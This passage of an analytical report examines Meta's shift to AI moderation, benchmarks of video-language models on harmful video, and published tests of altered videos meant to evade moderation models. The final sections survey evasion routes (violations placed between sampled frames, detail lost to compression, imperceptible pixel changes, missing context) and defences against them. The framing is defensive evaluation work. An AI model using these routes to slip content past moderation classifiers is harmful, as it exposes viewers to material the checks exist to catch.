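Both percentages cover many kinds of posts and advertisements, and neither account gives a figure for video. Both also describe only part of moderation. Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* explains that Meta's contractors review material that its AI systems or users have already flagged. Half of review requests is therefore far less than half of all uploads.

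Meta has not said how many of its thousands of contractors will lose their work. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that the company ended a major contract in February, leaving more than 1,000 Kenyan annotators jobless. Annotators label data, often to train AI, so this figure is not a count of dismissed moderators. TikTok has also cut reviewers, announcing a reorganisation in August 2025 that put several hundred moderation jobs in Britain at risk as it moved work to other offices and relied more on AI.

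On 25 November 2026 the Guardian published accounts from Meta employees who called the replacement of human reviewers a mess. They said the AI systems struggled with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often removed posts that the rules allowed. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports their complaint that even people with contacts inside Meta had trouble finding someone to correct a mistake. She writes that some teams had half or two-thirds of their former staff left, but according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), they lost half or two-thirds.

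These employees know the system from inside, but their accounts do not establish how often it makes mistakes. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, logged 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026). These figures do not establish an error rate either, because the group has not shown that every decision was wrong or made by AI. The increase could also partly reflect more people knowing where to report a case.

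Meta replied that claims of enforcement based on political affiliation or advocacy were baseless, and that users could appeal. It also repeated its figures of 13 and 10 percent.

### What Meta's comparison leaves out

The meaning of Meta's claim of 13 percent fewer mistakes depends on what counts as a mistake. If only wrongful removals count, the models remove fewer permitted posts. If missed violations also count, the models could make fewer mistakes overall by finding more violations, while still removing just as many permitted posts.

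Suppose a test contains 1,000 violations. Human reviewers catch 800 of them and wrongly remove 400 permitted posts, so they make 600 mistakes. A model that finds 10 percent more violations catches 880 and misses 120. If it also wrongly removes 402 permitted posts, it makes 522 mistakes, 13 percent fewer than the reviewers. Meta's claim would then be true, even though wrongful removals would have risen slightly.

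If people and models judged the same material, the claim also implies that the human reviewers missed at least one violation in 11. The models' recall cannot exceed 100 percent, so if they found 10 percent more violations, the reviewers' recall was at most 1/1.1, or about 91 percent. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company checks its systems against experienced reviewers. Meta has not said whether the reviewers in this comparison were from that group or were contractors working at normal speed.

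To judge the claim, a reader would need at least the following information:

- The size of the sample and how Meta chose it. If people make mistakes in 5 percent of decisions, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 human mistakes and 44 by the model, a difference that could easily arise by chance. With 20,000 decisions the totals would be about 1,000 and 870, which would be much stronger evidence.
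- Results for each category of violation. In March Meta said that its AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. Gains that large in one area could hide losses in others.
- Results for each language. Meta says its systems cover the languages of 98 percent of people online, but coverage is not accuracy.
- The source of the correct labels, and whether the people who set them could see the earlier decisions.
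- The threshold at which the models acted.
- Separate results for video, including how many frames the models received and whether they processed the sound. None of the early results that Meta published in March was for video alone.

Meta's claim and its employees' accounts could both be true if the claim describes an average across languages. Suppose 80,000 of 100,000 decisions are in English, and people make mistakes in 5 percent of cases in every language. They would make 4,000 mistakes in English and 1,000 in other languages. If the models made 25 percent fewer mistakes in English but 35 percent more in the other languages, they would make 3,000 and 1,350 mistakes respectively. Their total of 4,350 would be 13 percent lower than the human total of 5,000.

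It is also unclear which model Meta tested. The Decoder reported in June that Meta had been using Google's Gemini and had recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta gave the same two percentages in June and November, and in November it attributed them to its "latest tests". Muse Spark may have matched the earlier result exactly, or Meta may have repeated the June figures.

### Meta's routine error figures

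Meta regularly publishes an estimate of its precision but does not separate decisions by people from those by models. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so roughly one enforcement action in 12 was wrong. If human reviewers had a precision of 91 percent, a model that made 13 percent fewer wrongful removals and 10 percent more correct ones would have a precision of about 93 percent.

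Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) cites an earlier finding that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of the content people produced in a quarter. People produced hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1 percent of 200 billion would be 200 million, so the finding allows for up to that many wrongful removals.

Precision can also rise because a platform raises its thresholds and leaves more violations up. Social Media Today made a similar objection to Meta's first precision figures, arguing that the company was choosing to let more through. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that enforcement mistakes in the United States halved after Meta changed its policies that January to allow more speech. That was more than a year before the March announcement.

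Prevalence, Meta's estimate of how often people view violating content, provides better evidence for the language models. The prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 percent in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the drop to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Prevalence is close to view-weighted leakage, so a drop of more than a quarter would really benefit viewers. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16 to 0.20–0.21 percent, which Meta attributes to world events.

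The decline in nudity on Facebook may partly reflect a change in measurement. Meta said in March that it was beginning to use AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. Changes in labelling alone can substantially alter the measured prevalence. On Instagram, the figure for nudity rose from 0.06–0.07 to 0.09–0.11 percent in late 2025, which Meta attributed to better training and procedures for the reviewers who labelled the samples. That apparent increase was larger than the decrease on Facebook. Having people and the new tools label the same samples would show how much of the Facebook decrease was real.

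### A public comparison on 1,500 videos

Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *AI vs. Human Moderators*, give the details missing from Meta's claim. They work for Zefr, a brand safety company, which helps advertisers keep their ads away from unsuitable videos. They collected 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, 500 for each of three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. About a third were in English. Professional reviewers judged that 823 of the videos belonged in the category they were being checked for and 677 did not.

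The reviewers watched at most the first 60 seconds of each video, and the models received the same portion. Gemini processed the video file directly, while GPT-4o and Llama received still frames from each change of shot. All the models also had the title, any description, a thumbnail and a transcript. They answered yes-or-no questions such as whether the video featured alcohol, and one "yes" was enough to put the video in the category.

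The table converts the published precision and recall into approximate numbers of videos, rounded to the nearest five. The human row assumes that the accuracy measured on a checked sample held for the whole set.

| | Missed (of 823) | Wrongly flagged (of 677) | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 145 | 45 | 0.87 | $419 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 125 | 60 | 0.88 | $25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 35 | 135 | 0.90 | $28 |
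| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20 | 155 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 40 | 115 | 0.91 | $28 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 115 | 105 | 0.86 | $459 |
| Human reviewers | 25 | 15 | 0.98 | $974 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash's F1 score was only 0.07 below that of the human reviewers (0.91 against 0.98), but it wrongly flagged about ten times as many videos. It missed slightly fewer than they did. Levi and colleagues therefore suggest using such a model as a first filter and having people check what it flags. On this set, reviewers would have had about 960 videos to check instead of 1,500. The saving would be larger on a platform where a smaller share of videos belonged in the categories.

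GPT-4o's misses were concentrated in death, injury and military conflict, where its recall was only 64 percent. Giving it frames as well as text did not improve its overall F1 score, even though the images accounted for $381 of its $419 cost. Video did help Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose F1 score for the same category rose from 0.79 with text alone to 0.91.

Some errors suggest that the models sometimes relied on a word and ignored its context. All six put a Japanese video about caffeine addiction in the drugs category, and two did the same with a lawn-care company's video titled "grass dealer". The models generally did worse in languages other than English, a weakness that Meta's employees also describe. People made mistakes too. One reviewer failed to put a video about the fictional serial killer Dexter in the death and injury category, while all six models categorized it correctly.

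The human score probably overstates the reviewers' accuracy. A senior colleague measured it by verifying a sample of their decisions, while the models had to match labels that came from the same review process. For a borderline video, the colleague might accept whichever answer the reviewer had chosen, and a model that gave the other answer would be marked wrong. A fairer test would hide the reviewer's and the model's answers from the person who sets the correct label. This bias could explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged so many more safe videos.

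Brand safety is also a different task from deciding what to remove. An alcohol company may need to keep its advertisements away from children's videos that the platform allows, and an airline may not want its advertisement beside a news report about a war. For brand safety, the model mainly has to recognise the subject, while for removal it must also decide whether the video condemns or promotes what it shows and whether the rules make an exception for news, education or art. A wrong brand-safety flag may cost the uploader some advertising income, but a wrongful removal stops everyone from watching the video.

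The study therefore doesn't refute Meta's claim. Its models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Levi and colleagues used them without additional training, whereas Meta trained its models on its own decisions. Training can make a large difference, as it did for the ranker in TikTok's cascade.

An early TikTok experiment with GPT-4o points to the same conclusion. *Optimizing GPT for Video Understanding* (Beliaev, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the model with TikTok's own classifiers on seven categories used to decide which videos the company recommends. Half of the videos in each test set belonged to the category being tested. For sensitive and mature themes, GPT-4o missed 82 percent of the videos it should have flagged, while TikTok's trained classifier missed 50 percent. Replacing the 4,023-word policy in the prompt with a 96-word version reduced GPT-4o's miss rate by about 14 percentage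 points. The experiment did not test human reviewers separately, because human annotators had supplied the correct labels.

### What the models still need from people

Meta's models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions, including decisions on appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. A model trained this way can become more accurate than any one reviewer. Individual mistakes, such as misreading a caption when tired, are unlikely to follow a pattern, so the model learns mostly from the many correct decisions. But if most reviewers misunderstand the same dialect or apply a rule too strictly, the model will learn that mistake too.

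Testing a model against human reviewers' decisions would hide the mistakes it learned from them. Suppose reviewers made 500 mistakes in 10,000 decisions. A model that copied every decision would score 100 percent and make the same 500 mistakes. A better model might correct 300 of those mistakes and add 100 of its own, for a total of 300. It would disagree with the reviewers on 400 decisions and score only 96 percent, so ranking the models by agreement would put the less accurate one first.

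Labels from several reviewers reduce this risk. For its precision estimates, Meta may have two people label an item and ask a third to decide if they disagree, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). If each person is wrong with probability ε and their errors are independent, the probability that the final label is wrong is

ε² + 2ε(1 − ε)ε = 3ε² − 2ε³.

If three reviewers each err independently at a rate ε of 10 percent, the final label is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. But if all three misunderstand the same slang, the third opinion does not help. Having reviewers with different knowledge therefore matters as well as having enough of them, and a team that loses its only speakers of a language may no longer be able to tell whether the model's decisions in that language are right.

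A model still needs new labels after it is trained, because rules and slang change and people selling drugs or running scams adapt to whatever the platform removes. Past decisions become outdated fastest for drug sales and scams, which Meta considers especially suitable for AI. The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026) reports that Meta has begun using an AI agent to look for weaknesses in its safety systems, but includes no test results. Such an agent can find material that gets through, but someone still has to decide whether it breaks the rules.

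People also need to notice other failures. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives on Meta's platforms for what the company called a very brief period. Meta employees warned that automated mistakes affect more users because AI acts much faster than a person.

Appeals are another source of corrections. Meta has promised that people will make the final decision when a user appeals against a disabled account. It also promises that users can appeal decisions about individual posts, but does not say that a person will decide those appeals. Repro Uncensored logged 296 cases in which someone reported appealing. It could document a response in only 98 of them, and it is not known whether those responses came from people. In June 2026 the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, recommended human review for difficult appeals.

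If the same model reviews an appeal, it may repeat its original mistake. Suppose Meta wrongly removes 1,000 videos and 300 of the uploaders appeal. If human reviewers correct 80 percent of the mistakes appealed, they restore 240 videos. If the model reviews its own decisions and repeats 90 percent of those mistakes, it restores only 30. Meta could then record the other 270 videos as confirmed violations, and might train a later model on them.

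## Two benchmarks from 2026: HarmVideoBench and a test on AI-generated children's videos

Meta's employees complained that AI moderation struggles with nuance, and two benchmarks from the summer of 2026 help show where it struggles. HarmVideoBench tests whether a model can tell what a harmful video shows, what it means, and what a viewer must already know to understand the harm. The best models did almost as well as people on the first kind of question and about 30 percentage points worse on the last. The other benchmark covers AI-generated videos that young children may watch, and tests for subtler risks such as frightening images or dangerous acts without a warning. Nearly all the videos in both sets are harmful in some way, so neither benchmark can measure how often a model flags harmless videos.

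### Three questions about every video

To build *HarmVideoBench*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) started with about 1,900 videos from older research collections, moderation archives, YouTube and the Chinese platform Bilibili. They kept 1,379 that contained a clear sign of violence, hate, misinformation, sexual exploitation, dangerous behaviour or bullying. The average video lasts 92 seconds. About 56 percent are in English and 28 percent in Chinese.

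Each video has three multiple-choice questions, one at each of three levels, for a total of 4,137 questions. Suppose a video shows pupils putting a paper crown on a classmate. She looks at the floor while someone off camera says "All hail the queen" and others laugh. The crown has a discount shop's logo on it.

- A question about **observable evidence** might ask what the pupils put on her head.
- A question about **clip-internal meaning** might ask whether the speaker is praising or mocking her. A viewer can work this out from the laughter and her reaction.
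- A question about **beyond-clip reasoning** might ask why the logo makes the joke crueller. The viewer would have to know that pupils in that town use the shop's name as an insult for poorer families.

Annotators separated the second level from the third by asking whether a well-informed person could answer from the video and transcript alone. The second level can still be demanding. *CLARA* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2026) points out that hateful meaning can build up over several passages that each seem neutral, and that a model that compresses the whole video into one representation may lose a short but decisive moment.

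An openly available model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, generated the candidate questions. Two annotators reviewed each one, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. The annotators kept 4,137 of the 5,344 candidates and substantially rewrote 44 percent of those. They rejected any question that a model could answer just by spotting a slur or a slogan.

### Scores fall as questions need more context

Wu and colleagues tested 19 models without training them on the benchmark. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of them. "Thinking" versions write out intermediate reasoning before they answer.

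| | Observable evidence | Clip-internal meaning | Beyond-clip reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 98.9 | 97.5 | 96.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 84.6 | 65.8 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.4 | 83.4 | 63.9 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.7 | 82.9 | 63.2 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, thinking | 95.1 | 82.6 | 62.5 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, thinking | 91.2 | 79.4 | 59.5 | 76.7 |
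| Qwen3-VL-8B, standard | 73.3 | 63.7 | 48.1 | 61.7 |
| Random choice | 24.9 | 24.9 | 25.1 | 25.0 |

Newer models have since appeared and may score higher. But scores fall from the first level to the third in all 19 models, and increasing model size does little to prevent this. The largest Qwen thinking model has about 30 times as many parameters as the smallest but scores only three points higher on beyond-clip reasoning.

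Guessing makes the third-level scores look better than they are. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and picks one of four options at random for the rest, its score is

s = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (s − 0.25)/0.75.

On this assumption, Gemini 3.1 Pro could answer about 54 percent of the third-level questions, and the human annotators could answer about 95 percent.

Some of these failures concern context, not perception. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 4.0 percent of the first-level questions wrong, 15.4 percent of the second-level questions and 34.2 percent of the third-level questions. At most 19.4 percent of videos therefore had an error at either of the first two levels, so on at least 14.8 percent of videos the model failed only the third question. Sampling more frames would probably not have helped with most of those videos.

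A third-level score of 65.8 does not mean that Gemini would miss a third of violations. Some questions are about the harm a video might cause later, which a moderator may not need to know. In other cases, the visible evidence is enough to justify removing the video, even if the model gets the rest wrong.

The human scores are also unusually high. They come from four trained annotators who knew the benchmark's rules, and the benchmark includes only questions on which annotators had agreed. Reviewers new to the task would probably score lower, which would narrow the gap.

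Comparisons between models are less certain because the models may not have received the same input. Wu and colleagues say they represented each video by a transcript and 12 frames chosen where the picture changed noticeably, but their appendix lists Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude as receiving the video and its sound directly. Another model, Kimi K2.5, received written descriptions instead of the frames and still averaged 71.2 percent, so a good description seems to be enough for many questions. Wu and colleagues don't report how well a model scores when given only the question and the answer options, which would show how many answers it can guess without the video.

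Models did worst on third-level questions about Chinese videos. Wu and colleagues suggest that these more often depend on local slang, platform conventions or historical references.

### How a small model overtook the larger ones

Wu and colleagues also developed a method called boundary-constrained reasoning (BCR), which raised the average score of the standard Qwen3-VL-8B from 61.7 to 84.4, higher than the score of any of the 19 untrained models.

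BCR first predicts whether a question can be answered from the video alone and selects the most relevant frames and parts of the transcript. If the question needs outside context, BCR retrieves three notes from a collection of 3,316. It then works out what the video shows and means before it chooses an answer. This order is meant to keep the model from going straight from something in the video to a general claim about harm.

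Most of the 22.7-point improvement came from ordinary training on the benchmark's own questions. Training the same model on 965 of the videos without BCR raised its average by 18.8 points, to 80.5, and BCR added the other 3.9. The starting point was also low, since the standard Qwen3-VL-8B had the worst average of all 19 models. Its thinking version scored 76.7 with no such training.

BCR's notes come from the training videos too, and the same annotators worked on both the training and test questions. The method may therefore have learned how these annotators ask and answer questions, as well as something about harmful videos. On a platform, BCR would have no note about a new insult until someone wrote one. Wu and colleagues caution that the result doesn't mean the wider problem is solved.

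It is unclear which videos the published scores cover. Wu and colleagues set aside 276 videos for testing, with one question per level, so each correct answer should add about 0.36 points to a level's score. BCR's scores of 86.4 on the second level and 70.1 on the third don't match any whole number of correct answers. On the third level, for example, 193 correct answers would give 69.9 and 194 would give 70.3. The scores may be averages of several runs, or they may cover the full benchmark, in which case BCR answered many questions about videos it had trained on.

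Of the sampled mistakes that the ordinarily trained model made, 31.5 percent left out necessary context, 28.0 percent claimed a harm that the evidence did not support, and only 18.5 percent came from overlooking something in the video. Unsupported claims of harm made up 19.5 percent of BCR's sampled mistakes. On a real platform, such a claim could get a permitted video removed.

### What HarmVideoBench leaves out

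HarmVideoBench cannot measure wrongful removals because it has no permitted videos. A model that treated every video as harmful would lose no points. Context outside a video often makes it acceptable, as when a school uses the clip with the paper crown in a lesson against bullying, but the benchmark does not test whether models take such context into account. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the gap and suggest adding difficult harmless videos, such as documentaries about hate speech.

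The questions also contain hints that the model would not have on a platform. Asking why the logo makes the joke crueller reveals that the logo matters and that the joke is cruel. In moderation, the model would have to notice the logo among everything else on the screen and realise that it might matter. CapBench comes closer to testing this, since it measures which violating events a model mentions without a hint.

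A model that recognizes harm in a video may still misjudge whether a platform forbids it. Yang and colleagues found that general models often miss the exact boundaries that ByteDance enforces because they were not trained on its internal policies. HarmVideoBench uses one broad definition of harm and does not test whether a model can apply a particular platform's rules.

Finally, the benchmark is static. Only an adaptive test could show whether a model that understands a video also understands a version altered to evade it. The videos are also public, so some models may have been trained on them. Wu and colleagues argue that memorising a video would not be enough to answer the third-level questions. This is plausible, but a model could also have learned from articles or comments that explain the video.

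### AI-generated videos that children may watch

Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 605 videos from TikTok, YouTube and the Chinese platform RedNote for *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing*. Each had a visible mark or tag identifying it as AI-generated, and a tag such as "children" or "early education". Their benchmark, CAVSR, concerns the effect a video might have on children aged about three to six, whether or not its maker intended it for them.

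Three specialists in child education defined 26 risks, grouped into six categories, and labelled every video. A video can have several labels. Common ones include distorted bodies, dangerous behaviour that children might copy, missing safety warnings, confusing logic and frightening images. Racial or cultural discrimination and online security risks are much rarer. Many of these risks would not break a platform's ordinary rules, so a label is closer to a reason for an age restriction than for removal.

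Mi and colleagues also built a reviewing method, QVRS-E, that uses four copies of the same model. The first generates questions about possible risks, and the second answers them from 64 evenly spaced frames. The third checks whether the answers are sufficient or another round is needed, and the fourth writes a report with the risk labels. The first copy can draw on expert guidelines and records of earlier reviews when generating questions. The system adds its conclusion to those records after each video, so a mistake could affect later questions.

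The main measure is micro-F1, the F1 score for all the labels on all the videos pooled together.

| | Micro-F1, 26 risks | Micro-F1, six categories | At least one of top three labels correct, 26 risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.501 | 0.752 | 84.3% |
| QVRS-E with Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.450 | 0.698 | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.390 | 0.590 | 67.9% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.303 | 0.484 | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B alone | 0.241 | 0.418 | 55.4% |

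QVRS-E nearly doubled the score of Qwen3-VL-8B on the 26 risks. Most of the gain came from repeated questioning, which raised the score to 0.432 without the guidelines, while the guidelines alone raised it to 0.356. Asking several rounds of questions about 64 frames for every upload would take a lot of computation, so a platform would probably use such a method only late in a cascade.

The six-category scores look better than they are because most videos belong to several categories. When a model's first choice is correct for a video with n categories, that choice adds 1/n to its recall. Gemini's first choice was correct for 81.3 percent of videos, and its recall was 29.3 percent. These figures are possible only if the average video belongs to at least 0.813²/0.293, or about 2.3, of the six categories. A system that put every video in all six would then have perfect recall, a precision of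 at least 38 percent and a micro-F1 of at least 0.55. It would be useless to a platform but would score higher than GLM-4.6V-Flash or Qwen3-VL-8B alone.

The benchmark has few harmless videos for testing false alarms. Gemini's first three choices included a correct risk category for 91.2 percent of the 605 videos, so at most 53 videos could be free of every risk. Gemini and QVRS-E performed worse on the rare risks. When Mi and colleagues weighted all 26 risks equally, Gemini's F1 fell from 0.501 to 0.346 and QVRS-E's fell from 0.450 to 0.274.

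The description of the data has a smaller problem. Mi and colleagues say they began with 650 videos and removed 25, which would leave 625, but they do not explain what happened to the other 20.

### Why a harmless style can mislead a model

Videos with bright colours, rounded characters and cheerful music are usually harmless, so a model trained on ordinary uploads can learn to treat that style as evidence of safety. Suppose a simplified classifier adds up the evidence in a video and converts the total, z, into the probability of a violation using 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A character hitting another with a hammer adds 2, and a cartoon style subtracts 3. The probability would then be 88 percent for a scene with live actors and 27 percent for the same scene as a cartoon.

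Lowering a video's harm score for its cartoon style is often right, since slapstick is common in cartoons and usually allowed, but it fails when only the style is harmless. In the Elsagate episode, uploaders put popular cartoon characters into disturbing clickbait on a large scale. *Combating the Elsagate phenomenon* (2019) noted that most nudity and violence detectors at the time were designed for real footage of people, so they had little basis for recognising the same things in a drawing. *Malicious or Benign?* (2023) still described cartoons as a neglected area and assembled a set of malicious ones that were hard to detect.

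Generative AI has made such videos easier to produce. A machine-written entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI-Generated Content on Chinese Platforms Causes Harm and Triggers Regulatory Crackdown*, reports that WeChat and Douyin removed thousands of AI-generated videos, including children's animation that people had altered to make it harmful.

Some of the risks in CAVSR are hard to spot even for a model that ignores style. If a cheerful cartoon rabbit climbs onto a hot stove and comes to no harm, each frame may look harmless. But a four-year-old might copy the rabbit, and nobody in the video warns against it. To recognise that a warning is missing, a model has to consider the whole video and know what a young child would not know.

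Mi and colleagues describe cases in which a video's style misled a model. In one, an impossible hybrid creature appeared among people in a realistic scene. Qwen3-VL-8B on its own focused on surface details and missed the risk that a child might believe the scene was real, which QVRS-E found through its questions. In another, QVRS-E mistook the stiff movements of a harmless cartoon pig for abnormal behaviour, which Mi and colleagues attribute to the questioner's strong tendency to look for risks. Both systems missed a cue that appeared only briefly, because the sampled frames did not preserve it well.

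### What the older hate-video sets still measure

In most earlier benchmarks for harmful video, models gave each video a single label. For *HateMM*, Das, Raj and colleagues (2023) searched BitChute, a lightly moderated video site, for terms from lists of slurs. Annotators labelled 431 of 1,083 videos as hateful. The best model, which combined text, sound and pictures, had a precision of 74 percent and a recall of 76 percent on the hateful videos. Searching for slurs is a practical way to find examples, but it probably missed much hateful material that contains none, the kind that HarmVideoBench's third level is meant to cover.

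*MultiHateClip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) added Chinese videos and separated hateful videos from merely offensive ones. GPT-4V and other models of the time had trouble telling the two apart, and later researchers often avoided the problem by combining them. In the English half, this merges 82 hateful videos with 256 offensive ones, according to *Multimodal Hate Detection Using Dual-Stream Graph Neural Networks* (2025). A platform that bans hate speech but allows rude jokes would learn little from the combined score.

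Wu and colleagues classify HateMM and MultiHateClip as label-only, which fits how researchers usually score them better than it fits their contents. HateMM's annotators also marked the group each video targeted and which part of the video was hateful, on average about two-thirds of its length. *Towards Training-free Multimodal Hate Localisation with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that both sets have labels for parts of videos, and that MultiHateClip also records the victims and whether the hate is in the words, sound or pictures. HarmVideoBench goes further by testing a model's interpretation separately from its recognition of visible evidence. CAVSR still tests labelling, but with far more labels.

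The major advantage of the older sets over both new ones is that they contain many videos that are not hateful. *Training-Free and Interpretable Hateful Video Detection via Multi-stage Adversarial Reasoning* (Yang, Zhang and Fu, 2026) tested models on HateMM without training them for the task. With a simple prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of 98.5 percent but a precision of only 51.6 percent. Over the whole set, that would mean missing about six hateful videos and wrongly flagging about 400 of the 652 others. The rate of false flags should be much lower on ordinary uploads, because the videos in HateMM all came from searches for slurs. But the result shows that a model can catch almost every harmful video and still wrongly flag too many others to be used for automatic removal.

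The same model's recall was only 60.9 percent on Chinese videos from MultiHateClip, where the task was to find both hateful and offensive material. High recall in one language and under one definition of hate therefore did not guarantee high recall elsewhere.

Yang, Zhang and Fu then had the models argue both for and against calling a video hateful before deciding. On HateMM, this reduced Gemini's wrong flags from about 400 to 290 but increased missed hateful videos from about 6 to 14. Many platforms would accept that tradeoff. A benchmark with only hateful videos would have shown the eight extra misses but not the roughly 110 wrong flags the method prevented.

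## Tests on altered video, and what defences can guarantee

Neither HarmVideoBench nor CAVSR tests evasion, because their videos weren't altered to mislead a model. Published tests of altered video help show where a system loses information and which defences could keep it. Most use general footage and older models, so they don't show how often evasion succeeds on a real platform. One defence, randomised smoothing, has a mathematical guarantee, but only against very small changes to pixel values.

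### Classifying evasion by what it strains

*Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that video models can leave plainly visible harmful material out of their answers. To prevent this, a platform has to know which part of its system failed. Evasion can interfere with five parts of the system, and a single altered video may affect several of them.

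**Sampling** fails when the violation falls between the frames the model receives. A platform can measure this by having annotators mark when each violation in a test set starts and ends, and comparing recall for short and long ones. If recall is much lower for short violations, more frames should help, as with the four-second assault in the UNIVID example. Content-aware sampling keeps the total number of frames the same but takes more of them where the picture changes or where a quick first check finds something relevant. That check can also be wrong, so the platform should still take some frames at regular intervals.

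**Fine visual detail** can be lost even when the model receives the frame, because the system shrinks the picture or merges its visual tokens. The platform should measure how recall varies with the size of the decisive detail, once with normal compression and once with as little as the model allows. A large difference between the two results means that compression is losing evidence. The platform can then process selected frames at a higher resolution, examine parts of them separately, or use a text-recognition program for small print.

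When a model combines **picture, sound and text**, one can outweigh another that should have decided the outcome. To measure how often this happens, a platform can also check each one separately and count the violations that at least one of these checks caught but the combined decision missed. If there are many, the platform should keep the separate checks and send a video to review if any of them flags it.

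Neural networks in general may give a different answer after **pixel changes too small to notice**. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) found substantial instability in vision-language models even when the changes preserved the meaning of the picture and the question. The platform should measure how many decisions differ between original videos and their altered copies, with separate counts for violations that become approved and permitted videos that become flagged. Training on altered examples and randomised smoothing are the main defences.

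**Context** is the hardest part to defend because the knowledge needed to judge the video is not in the video, as with the third-level questions in HarmVideoBench. The platform needs a test set of violations that depend on such knowledge, and of similar videos that the rules allow. The knowledge has to come from recent examples, information about the account, and reviewers who know the language and the community.

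### A benchmark with altered general videos

In *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 23 video models on 30 tasks, one of which measured sensitivity to small pixel changes. For that task, they took 100 videos from MVBench, a general test of video understanding, and used an automated method to alter selected frames. The changes were meant to be imperceptible to people but to make models more likely to misclassify the video.

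The benchmark reports the average fall in accuracy, precision, recall and F1. GPT-4o's scores fell by 5.0, 5.3, 5.0 and 5.6 points, an average of 5.2. A negative figure means the model scored higher on the altered videos.

| Model | Correct on originals (of 100) | Correct on altered videos (of 100) | Average drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69 | 64 | 5.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 | 50 | 6.5 |
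| Claude 4 Sonnet | 52 | 54 | −1.6 |
| ShareGPT4Video-8B | 41 | 33 | 7.5 |
| Video-ChatGPT-7B | 1 | 1 | −4.5 |

Video-ChatGPT-7B has the best figure in the last column because it classified only one original video correctly, which left its score almost no room to fall. Claude 4 Sonnet's result also hides weaker performance. Its scores did not fall, but it classified ten fewer altered videos correctly than GPT-4o. On this evidence, a platform that expected altered videos would choose GPT-4o, despite its larger drop.

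A net change can also hide answers that changed in opposite directions. Claude 4 Sonnet's two extra correct answers could mean that it corrected two mistakes and made no new ones, or that it corrected 22 and got 20 previously correct answers wrong. Reporting the share of originally correct answers that became wrong would distinguish these cases.

With only 100 videos, the small differences are also uncertain. If GPT-4o's five lost answers were the only ones that changed, and alterations were equally likely to help or hurt, all five changes would go the same way by chance about one time in 16.

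The benchmark also tested how well the models described altered videos. Its combined scores imply that GPT-4o lost about 11 points and Claude 4 Sonnet about 7, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost almost nothing, even though it had the largest drop of the three in classification. A platform that uses one model to describe videos and another to judge them, as ByteDance does, would have to test both tasks.

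Even a large and precise version of this test would not measure moderation. MVBench's questions cover general matters such as actions and objects, and the benchmark counts any change from a right answer to a wrong one as a loss. In moderation, it also matters which wrong answer the model gives. If an alteration makes a model label a violent video as sexual, the platform still flags it, but if the model approves the video, viewers see it. Moderation also involves a removal threshold and written rules, which general classification lacks.

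All three commercial models have since been superseded, so their scores are weak evidence about the models platforms could use now. The benchmark is still a useful example of what to report, and of how ranking models only by how much their scores drop can mislead.

Plain random noise reduced accuracy more than the designed changes did. In a separate test on 200 videos, accuracy fell by 26.2 points for GPT-4o, 41.9 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 14.1 for Claude 4 Sonnet. The noise was meant to imitate faulty transmission and poor sensors, which affect plenty of honest uploaders. A platform therefore shouldn't treat poor picture quality as a sign of evasion, but it needs to know its error rates on such footage. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) similarly argues for testing everyday faults in pictures, and found that more parameters did not in themselves make a model more robust.

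### Why cleaning the frames recovers so little

Many older defences try to clean a picture before the model processes it, for example by removing fine noise or rebuilding the image. Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, tested eleven such defences on five openly available video-language models. Each test video contained sexual material, violence or crime that the undefended model had missed, so the share detected after cleaning measures how much the defence recovered.

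The researchers tried 825 combinations of model, defence, type of content and type of evasion, with 100 videos for each. In the great majority, the defence recovered less than 10 percent of the missed videos, and often none. The order of operations explains much of this. If v is the video, the system's answer is

answer = h(g(d(S(v)))),

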